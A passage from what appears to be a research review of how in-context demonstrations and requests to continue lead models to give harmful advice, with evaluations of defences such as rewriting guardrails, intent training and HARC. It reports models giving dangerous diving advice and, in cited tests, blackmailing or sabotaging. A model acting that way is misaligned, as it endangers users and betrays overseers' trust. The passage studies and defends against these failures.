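| Log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. Even a log that attributed the advice to an assistant had little effect until the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same way. With that request, ordinary documents led to more misalignment than the demonstrations did. The demonstrations contained no explicit request, but the empty space after eight similar answers seems to have worked as an implicit request for a ninth.

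The request had a similar effect on how Gemini used retrieved documents. Liu and colleagues built a library with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, retrieved eight for each question and used the same eight under both framings. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, and to 18.8% and 54.5% when it asked the model to follow the behaviour in them. These questions were on the same subjects as the documents. On the 64 broad questions, the retrieved finance documents caused much less misalignment, and the difference between framings was not statistically significant.

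### Harmful and safe content

The request to continue might make a model careless whatever text comes before it. To check this, Liu and colleagues wrote a safe counterpart to each piece of bad advice, on the same subject and in a similar style. Their first versions were about half as long as the harmful ones, so they rewrote them to match the harmful ones' length to within two words. They tested all four combinations on the 35 unrelated questions.

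| Content of the documents | No request to continue | Request to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice | 0% | 54.3% |
| Harmful sports advice | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe financial advice | 0% | 0% |
| Safe sports advice | 0% | 0% |

For finance, the request raised misalignment by 54.3 points with harmful advice but did not raise it with safe advice. Neither the harmful advice nor the request was enough alone to produce misalignment. Each zero rate comes from 70 answers, so the true rates could be as high as about 5%, still far below 54%.

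The structure of the prompt mattered here only when the content was harmful, which is evidence against one version of the strong claim. If an invitation to continue could weaken a model's safety training regardless of content, it should have had some effect with safe advice too.

The result is less informative about the reversed statements, because "structure" in this experiment means how the text is presented, not the structure of the task. Continuing a series of sensible advice produces more sensible advice on any subject. None of the safe advice had a relation like reversal, which can become harmful when the subject changes.

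### False statements that harm nobody

Wrong answers to trivia questions are closer to the running example. Afonin and colleagues paired questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, with false answers, such as that the colour red angers bulls. They removed directly harmful pairs. After 16 of these examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers to 24% of the test questions, and seven of the eight other models gave some misaligned answers too.

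The demonstrations all answer questions incorrectly. Copying this pattern on a question about bulls produces a harmless myth. But in another test question, a person with no training planned to scuba dive alone in the ocean, and Gemini 3 Pro replied, "Nothing bad will happen." Its reasoning described a conflict between continuing the pattern of incorrect answers and giving safe advice, and it followed the pattern. On another attempt, it gave safe advice and listed the ways a diver could die.

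This supports the strong claim for a susceptible model, because nearly harmless falsehoods led it to give dangerous advice. But one of the remaining examples said that tap water is safe to drink, which could hurt someone where it isn't. The model may also have inferred that the speaker was unreliable instead of inferring a rule about wrong answers, in which case the effect is closer to that of the biographical facts.

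Liu and colleagues found that presentation matters for falsehoods too. Demonstrations of false beliefs produced 16 points more misalignment than the same beliefs in documents. When the documents came with a request to continue, 33% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for their safe counterparts. False trivia can therefore replace dangerous advice as the harmful content in the two-by-two experiment, though its effect is weaker.

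Afonin and colleagues found that a short instruction can change how a model resolves the conflict. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first lowered its rate from 24% to 1%, while telling it to put the context first raised the rate to 41%. The safety instruction also lowered the rates of the three other models they tested, two of them to zero. These models could therefore apply the rule "answer wrongly unless it is dangerous" when told the exception, but they didn't reliably infer it from the demonstrations alone.

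### Who wrote the earlier text

Software usually labels each message in a model's context with a role, which shows whether it came from the user, the assistant or a tool such as a search engine. A model could use these labels to distinguish its own past behaviour from material that came from elsewhere.

To test this, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers either in earlier assistant replies or in tool results. The final user message either asked the model to continue the earlier pattern or did not. They measured whether the role changed the effect of the request with

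$$\Gamma = \big[\text{EM}_{\text{assistant, request}} - \text{EM}_{\text{assistant, none}}\big] - \big[\text{EM}_{\text{tool, request}} - \text{EM}_{\text{tool, none}}\big],$$

where $\text{EM}$ is the rate of misaligned answers. $\Gamma$ is zero if the request works equally well in both roles.

| Model and advice | Assistant replies: no request → request | Tool results: no request → request | $\Gamma$ (points) |
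|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% → 52.4% | 0% → 44.8% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% → 45.7% | 1.0% → 45.7% | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% → 35.2% | 0% → 1.0% | 34.3 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% → 19.0% | 0% → 1.9% | 17.1 |

Gemini followed the pattern almost equally whether it appeared in the assistant's replies or in tool results. Grok followed it in the assistant's replies but mostly did not follow it in tool results. Asked how society should treat criminals, Grok once declined to continue the pattern from the tool results and recommended rehabilitation instead. Software that merges replies and tool results into one block of text would remove the labels that seem to protect Grok.

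The difference for Grok was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the test had little chance of detecting it. The test compared seven groups of questions, so the smallest possible p-value was $2/2^7$, or about 0.016. Correcting for three tests raises this to 0.047, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the size of the difference is better evidence than the p-value.

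The measured misalignment rates for Gemini may be too low. A human rater checked 11 of its answers to prompts with the request and found all of them misaligned, while the judge model had flagged only two. The sample was small and deliberately included some difficult cases, but every error the rater found was a misaligned answer that the judge had missed.

### Which models showed the effect

In Grok 4.1, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 11 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs, smaller than in Gemini. Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no misalignment with either demonstrations or documents. Most of the older open models in the Qwen and Mistral families showed little or no misalignment, even with up to 128 examples, and often refused or became incoherent.

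Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 only in an initial screen, with 32 answers in each condition. That is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one as small as Kimi's, because a model with Kimi's 6% rate would give no misaligned answers in 32 about one time in eight.

The screen also didn't include an explicit request to continue, and such a request had the largest effect on Gemini. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested a similar request by giving models a record of three harmful actions and asking them to choose the next one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful action under neutral instructions, but did so 96% and 91% of the time when told to stay consistent with the record. When the recorded actions were safe, the same instruction produced harmful choices at most 8% of the time in any of the 17 models. The models had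 to pick from a short list with their reasoning switched off, so these rates don't apply to open questions. Still, they suggest that a model can avoid copying demonstrations on its own but copy them when explicitly asked.

Newer versions of the two most affected models are now available. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and added Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon in November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026; *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on any of these four. In nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model, Afonin and colleagues found clearly more misalignment in the larger one five times and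 clearly less only once, so it would be risky to assume that the new models are safer because they are more capable.

The number of examples also had inconsistent effects. Afonin and colleagues found that misalignment in Gemini 3 Pro rose as they increased the number of false statements from two to 32. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with financial advice and found misalignment rates of about 40% with two to eight examples, but 9% with 32 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The belief-dynamics formula can't produce such a fall, because more evidence for a concept can only raise its probability. Longer prompts may make the harmful pattern easier for the model to recognise. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples at each length, so the choice of examples could also explain the fall.

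### A system message that marks context as evidence

If a model goes wrong because it treats text as behaviour to continue, a developer could tell it to treat the text as evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini with two kinds of user message that had led it to continue the bad advice. One made the request directly, and the other added a false claim of authority. The researchers kept the user messages the same and added a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence.

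Without the system message, between 40% and 56% of answers were misaligned, depending on the subject and the kind of request. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four conditions were misaligned, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5% in each condition. The model could still use the material for its proper purpose. In all 64 attempts in a separate check with similar system messages, it found a code that appeared only in the untrusted text.

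The improvement is large, but it isn't a general defence. A system message normally takes priority over a user's message, so the model may have followed it because of that priority, rather than because of what it said about the source of the text. The researchers also tested only one model against fixed wordings. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, spread their requests over several turns or gain control of the system message.

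Marking the context as evidence also has a drawback when the examples are meant to teach a task. A developer who adds demonstrations to show a format or style wants the model to continue them. A system message telling the model to treat the shop-and-soup statements only as evidence would probably prevent the dangerous answer about the red light, but it might also disrupt the word game.

### Ordinary instruction following

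Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts the two-by-two result. A model that does as it is asked will give reckless answers when asked to continue reckless advice and sensible ones when asked to continue sensible advice. On this account, the 54% rate measures obedience to a bad request, and Gemini need not have inferred anything about its own character. This is similar to the role-play objection to the persona experiments.

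The explanation is less complete for the original demonstrations, because nothing in them explicitly asked the model to continue. We would have to count eight answers in the same style as an instruction, and that makes instruction following hard to distinguish from in-context learning. The false trivia has the same problem, because a model that infers "answer wrongly" from examples could be said to follow an unstated instruction.

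Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in GPT-OSS-20B. They found a direction in its activations associated with the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Steering the model away from this direction lowered its misalignment rate from 20% to between 13% and 19%, but steering it along random directions gave rates from 6% to 22%. They therefore do not claim that the direction causes the behaviour.

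## Can safety training and screening judge the inferred task?

A system message that marks examples as evidence can stop a model from continuing bad advice, but it could also stop the model from learning a task the examples are meant to teach. A more selective remedy would let the model infer reversal from the statements about the shop and the soup, and then check what reversal does to the road-safety rule. Researchers have developed several checks that might do this by examining a plain restatement of the prompt, the user's intent, the likely consequences of an answer, or the model's internal activity. Most were designed for disguised requests, so it is uncertain how they would handle a prompt in which nothing is disguised.

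### Restating the prompt in plain language

If a model is safe with plain requests but not with the same requests in unusual forms, one remedy is to translate everything into plain requests. Broomfield and colleagues, who defined structural safety generalisation, built a defence on this idea, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail:

1. A language model receives the whole prompt and rewrites it as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
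2. The protected model receives the rewritten instruction. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal.
3. If it doesn't refuse, it answers the original prompt in its original form.

The last step is useful for demonstrations, because any prompt that passes the check keeps its examples.

Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o in both roles, on requests with text spread over several images. Without protection, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 44% of the harmful requests and refused 13% of harmless requests in the same formats. With the guardrail, the rates were 6% and 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative from Nvidia, let through 7% of the harmful requests but refused 42% of the harmless ones.

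These results are close to what two independent checks would produce. When only the restatement was checked, 14% of the harmful requests got through and 6% of the harmless ones were refused. If errors on the restatement and the original prompt are independent, a harmful request passes both checks with probability $0.44 \times 0.14 \approx 0.06$, and a harmless one fails at least one with probability $1 - 0.87 \times 0.94 \approx 0.18$. So restating a request seems to give the model a second chance to detect harm, but it can't correct an unnecessary refusal, because the original prompt must also pass.

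For the road-safety query, how clearly the danger shows depends on how the rewriter phrases the task. "Write the opposite of a statement" gives the rule but omits the query, and no model would refuse it. "Write the opposite of the rule that drivers must stop at a red light" includes both but still sounds like an exercise. The danger is plain only in a version such as "Tell drivers that they need not stop at a red light." To write that version, the rewriter has to apply the inferred rule to the query, which is nearly the same as answering the prompt, and the guardrail's instructions forbid that.

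Rewriting demonstrations is also harder than reading text from images, because the instruction isn't written anywhere. Liu, Wan and Liu found that models can apply a rule from examples more accurately than they can state it. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the protected model, but equal capability may not be enough if a model can follow a rule it can't describe. Similarly, if a prompt lists biographical facts and then asks about dinner guests, a rewriter could reasonably reduce it to "Name some dinner guests" and lose the persona.

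### Asking what the user wants

Another approach is to have the model work out the purpose of a request before responding. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) fine-tuned models to do this. The researchers started with 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with its plain version. A teacher model used each pair to write out how the disguised request leads to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. For every harmful request, the researchers added five harmless ones, also with the intent written out, so that the model would learn to state a purpose without treating every request as harmful.

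They tested the method, called Intent-FT, on 100 harmful requests under several automated attacks. The table compares it with a simpler defence that only prompts the model to analyse intent. The figures are the share of requests for which an attack obtained an answer that a judge model scored 10 out of 10, the most harmful rating.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Prompt to analyse intent | Intent-FT |
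|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated rewording | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive search | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated rewording | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive search | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Repeated rewording | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive search | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Training helped much more reliably than prompting, but counting only scores of 10 makes the defence look somewhat better than it is. For Qwen under adaptive search, the average score across all 100 answers was still 7.5, so the 51 answers below the maximum averaged about 5.

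The method suits disguised requests because they have a hidden purpose, which the teacher always knew during training. In the road-safety example, the user's intent is to get the opposite of the rule, as in the earlier lines. That purpose is innocent, so a model that judged by intent would answer, and even a perfect understanding of what the user wants could not prevent harm that nobody intends.

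Intent-FT might work better when the demonstrations build a habit of complying and the final request is openly harmful. The statement of intent would come between the demonstrations and the reply, and Dai and Patel found that text near the end of the prompt has the most influence on compliance. Yeo and colleagues did not test this. They left out attacks that use demonstrations because these succeeded less than half the time even against undefended models.

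### Asking what the answer would do

The reversed road-safety rule is dangerous because of what a driver might do after reading it, so it seems right to judge the rule by its likely consequences. Wu and colleagues, who built CB-Bench, also made CS-Chain-4k, a training set of 4,000 prompts, each with a response that reasons about consequences before answering. They trained models on this set and, for comparison, trained the same models on the same prompts with more general safety reasoning, and again with that reasoning removed.

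Training Qwen2.5-7B on CS-Chain-4k cut its rate of unsafe answers to persuasively reworded requests from 73% to 35%. Training on the version without written reasoning cut it to 37%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the reasoning added little on this test. Prompting the original model to consider consequences lowered the rate further, to 27%, but the model then answered only 50% of a set of harmless requests that contained alarming words, compared with 71% after training on CS-Chain-4k.

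The reasoning looks better on CB-Bench. The table covers requests whose wording suggests the opposite of their outcome, and the last column is the sum of the two error rates.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 74.5 |
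| Qwen2.5-7B | Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 69.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.1% | 17.3% | 87.4 |
| Mistral-7B | No reasoning | 8.7% | 74.2% | 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B | General safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Consequence reasoning | 20.0% | 51.3% | 71.3 |

A model that refused at random would have a sum of 100 at any refusal rate, because refusing more often only trades one error for the other. Training without reasoning barely changed the sum, so it mainly made the models refuse more. Consequence reasoning lowered it by about 16 points in both models, which suggests they got better at judging outcomes. General safety reasoning achieved most of the same improvement. However, over-refusal doubled in Qwen and tripled in Mistral.

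The running example exposes a gap in this training data. Wu and colleagues assume that the question, not the background sentence, determines the outcome. But with the reversed statements, the final line is good advice by itself, and the earlier lines make the answer dangerous. The researchers also measured which words most influenced a model's first output tokens, and found that CS-Chain-4k had shifted influence from the background to the question. This shift is desirable on CB-Bench, but demonstrations are part of the background, so the training may draw the model's attention away from them.

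The answer may be easier to judge after the model has drafted it. A filter can check "Drivers need not stop at a red light" without identifying the rule that produced it. Wu and colleagues describe a shift in research towards training that aims for safe outputs while preserving helpfulness, and cite OpenAI's work on "output-centric" safety training as an example. But a filter that checks only the output would also block the teacher's word game. If it checks the whole conversation instead, it might approve the game even when software will pass only the last line to a learner driver. To tell these cases apart, a judge would need to know who will read the output and how much of the context they will see.

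### Tying recognition to refusal

HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues developed, works on the model's hidden states directly. It is meant for models that detect harm but don't refuse. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ measure how closely the hidden state at the end of a request aligns with the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure alignment with the refusal direction just before the reply. For harmful requests, training minimises

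$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which reaches zero only when both alignments are at least $m$. For harmless requests, a similar term penalises any positive alignment with either direction. The researchers applied the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the reply, and added a term that keeps the model's responses to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

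HARC lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 43% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike the consequence data, HARC did not cause a large rise in over-refusal. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, refusals fell from 11% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9% to 2.6% for Qwen. On a second test of over-refusal, they fell for Qwen and rose by less than one percentage point for Llama.

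The success rate of one attack, which presents a harmful request as a programming exercise, fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. The hidden states for these prompts resembled those for harmless prompts, so there was little recognition of harm to strengthen. Adding preference optimisation cut the attack's success rate on Llama to 6% but raised Llama's refusals on the second over-refusal test from 8% to 20%. On Qwen, it worsened the average over the four attacks.

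This attack is probably the best guide to how HARC would treat the road-safety query, since both prompts look like ordinary exercises. If reversing the rule produces no harm signal, HARC has nothing to connect to refusal. An analysis of Qwen2.5-7B by Wu and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They trained a simple classifier on requests whose wording and outcome agreed. In the middle layers, it identified harmful outcomes almost perfectly even when the wording was misleading, though its accuracy fell again in later layers. But those requests contained no demonstrations, so the model didn't have to infer a task before assessing the outcome.

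Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity without retraining it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is giving this more attention because models increasingly reason without writing the reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Unwritten reasoning is a problem for methods that check a model's stated intent or its account of the consequences, because a model could infer reversal and apply it without mentioning either step. However, monitoring internal activity for bad motives might not flag the road-safety answer, because a model that treats the task as a word game has no bad motive to detect.

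### More cases or better reasons

All of these training methods rely on a limited set of examples, so their value depends on how well the training generalizes to new situations. One answer is to add examples in the form that safety training missed. Xiao and colleagues did this after finding that harmless fine-tuning on lists made a model more willing to answer harmful requests for lists. Their method, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples rewritten in the style of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers to test requests in the fine-tuning style.

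| Fine-tuning style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

For poems and legal documents, only the matching examples fully protected the model. Matching mattered less with a real collection of varied instructions, where ordinary examples lowered the rate by 3.7 points and SafeStyle lowered it by 4.5.

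A version of SafeStyle for demonstrations might train a model on prompts that teach a text operation through harmless examples and end with a query on which the operation would be dangerous. The correct reply would make an exception for that query. By the exception argument, this training would raise the prior probability of "reverse unless dangerous" and lower the ceiling on harm. But the operations that demonstrations might convey are much harder to list than the common styles of writing. Training on dangerous reversals might not help when the demonstrations teach the model to remove qualifications and the query is a medicine label.

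Safety training might carry over more widely if it teaches the reasons behind good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this data.

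They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude had revised each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the misalignment rate was 19%, so the same improvement required good advice, not just advice about ethics.

Giving reasons for refusals could help because most refusals in safety training fit both "refuse what sounds harmful" and "refuse what causes harm". An explanation that describes the consequences is much more likely under the second policy, so it gives the model evidence for that policy that the refusal alone doesn't provide. This would also explain why prompts with written reasoning lowered the combined errors on CB-Bench, while the same prompts without it barely lowered them.

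Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found: training on situations like those in their test improved the test scores without reducing misalignment in separate audits. They claim that some training data generalises much better than the rest.

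Results on training with documents conflict more sharply. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories of well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, improvements from constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement.

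OpenAI has had more success with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target traits such as truthfulness. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B. The training improved the model's scores on standard alignment tests and made it more resistant to prompts that push it towards a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on other models, which the researchers attribute partly to the quality of their training data.

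Teaching a model the reasons for safe behaviour looks more promising for inferred tasks than trying to cover every case. It is most likely to help when the model already notices the danger. Gemini 3 Pro did notice it, and its reasoning weighed safe diving advice against a pattern of false answers, but it followed the pattern. A model that sees the road-safety query purely as a word game might know the reasons for giving safe advice and not realise that they apply.

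### The costs of checking

Extra refusals would affect many people who use demonstrations for good purposes. Moderators may need to give a model examples of labelled insults so it can classify new ones, and a teacher may want safety rules reversed so pupils can correct them. Since harmful prompts are presumably rare among prompts with demonstrations, even a small rise in over-refusal could outweigh the benefits.

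Suppose that one such prompt in 1,000 would lead to harm, and that the Structure Rewriting Guardrail changes the error rates as it did in the image tests. For every 1,000 prompts, it would prevent 0.38 harmful answers and refuse about 40 more harmless requests, or roughly 105 extra unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This estimate is rough because the rise in unnecessary refusals from 13% to 17% was measured on 90 harmless instructions in two formats and amounts to about seven prompts. HARC's results on XSTest also show that improving safety doesn't have to cause over-refusal.

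The guardrail also adds computation. A harmless request requires a rewrite, a response to the rewritten version and then the real answer. If the prompt has a long list of demonstrations, the rewriter has to process all of them. Stating an intent or reasoning about consequences adds text to every reply. HARC and SafeStyle need extra training but add no steps when the model is in use.

A rewriter or judge that reads the demonstrations may also be influenced by them. It could continue the pattern and return a reversed rule instead of describing the task. Marking the examples as evidence might prevent this. Here, the marking wouldn't interfere with the word game, because the model that answers would still see the original prompt. But it wouldn't help a judge that simply misunderstands the task.

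None of the studies of these remedies tested them on harmless demonstrations in a prompt. SafeStyle comes closest because it addresses harmless examples that weaken refusals, but those examples change the model's weights. A direct test could reuse the comparison for measuring a harm signal, in which the model either reverses or copies the road-safety rule and a trivial statement. A remedy that judges the inferred task should make the model refuse, or add a warning, only when the task is to reverse the road-safety rule. If the model also refused to copy the rule, it would be reacting to the subject of road safety, and if it refused to reverse the trivial statement, it would be reacting to reversal itself.
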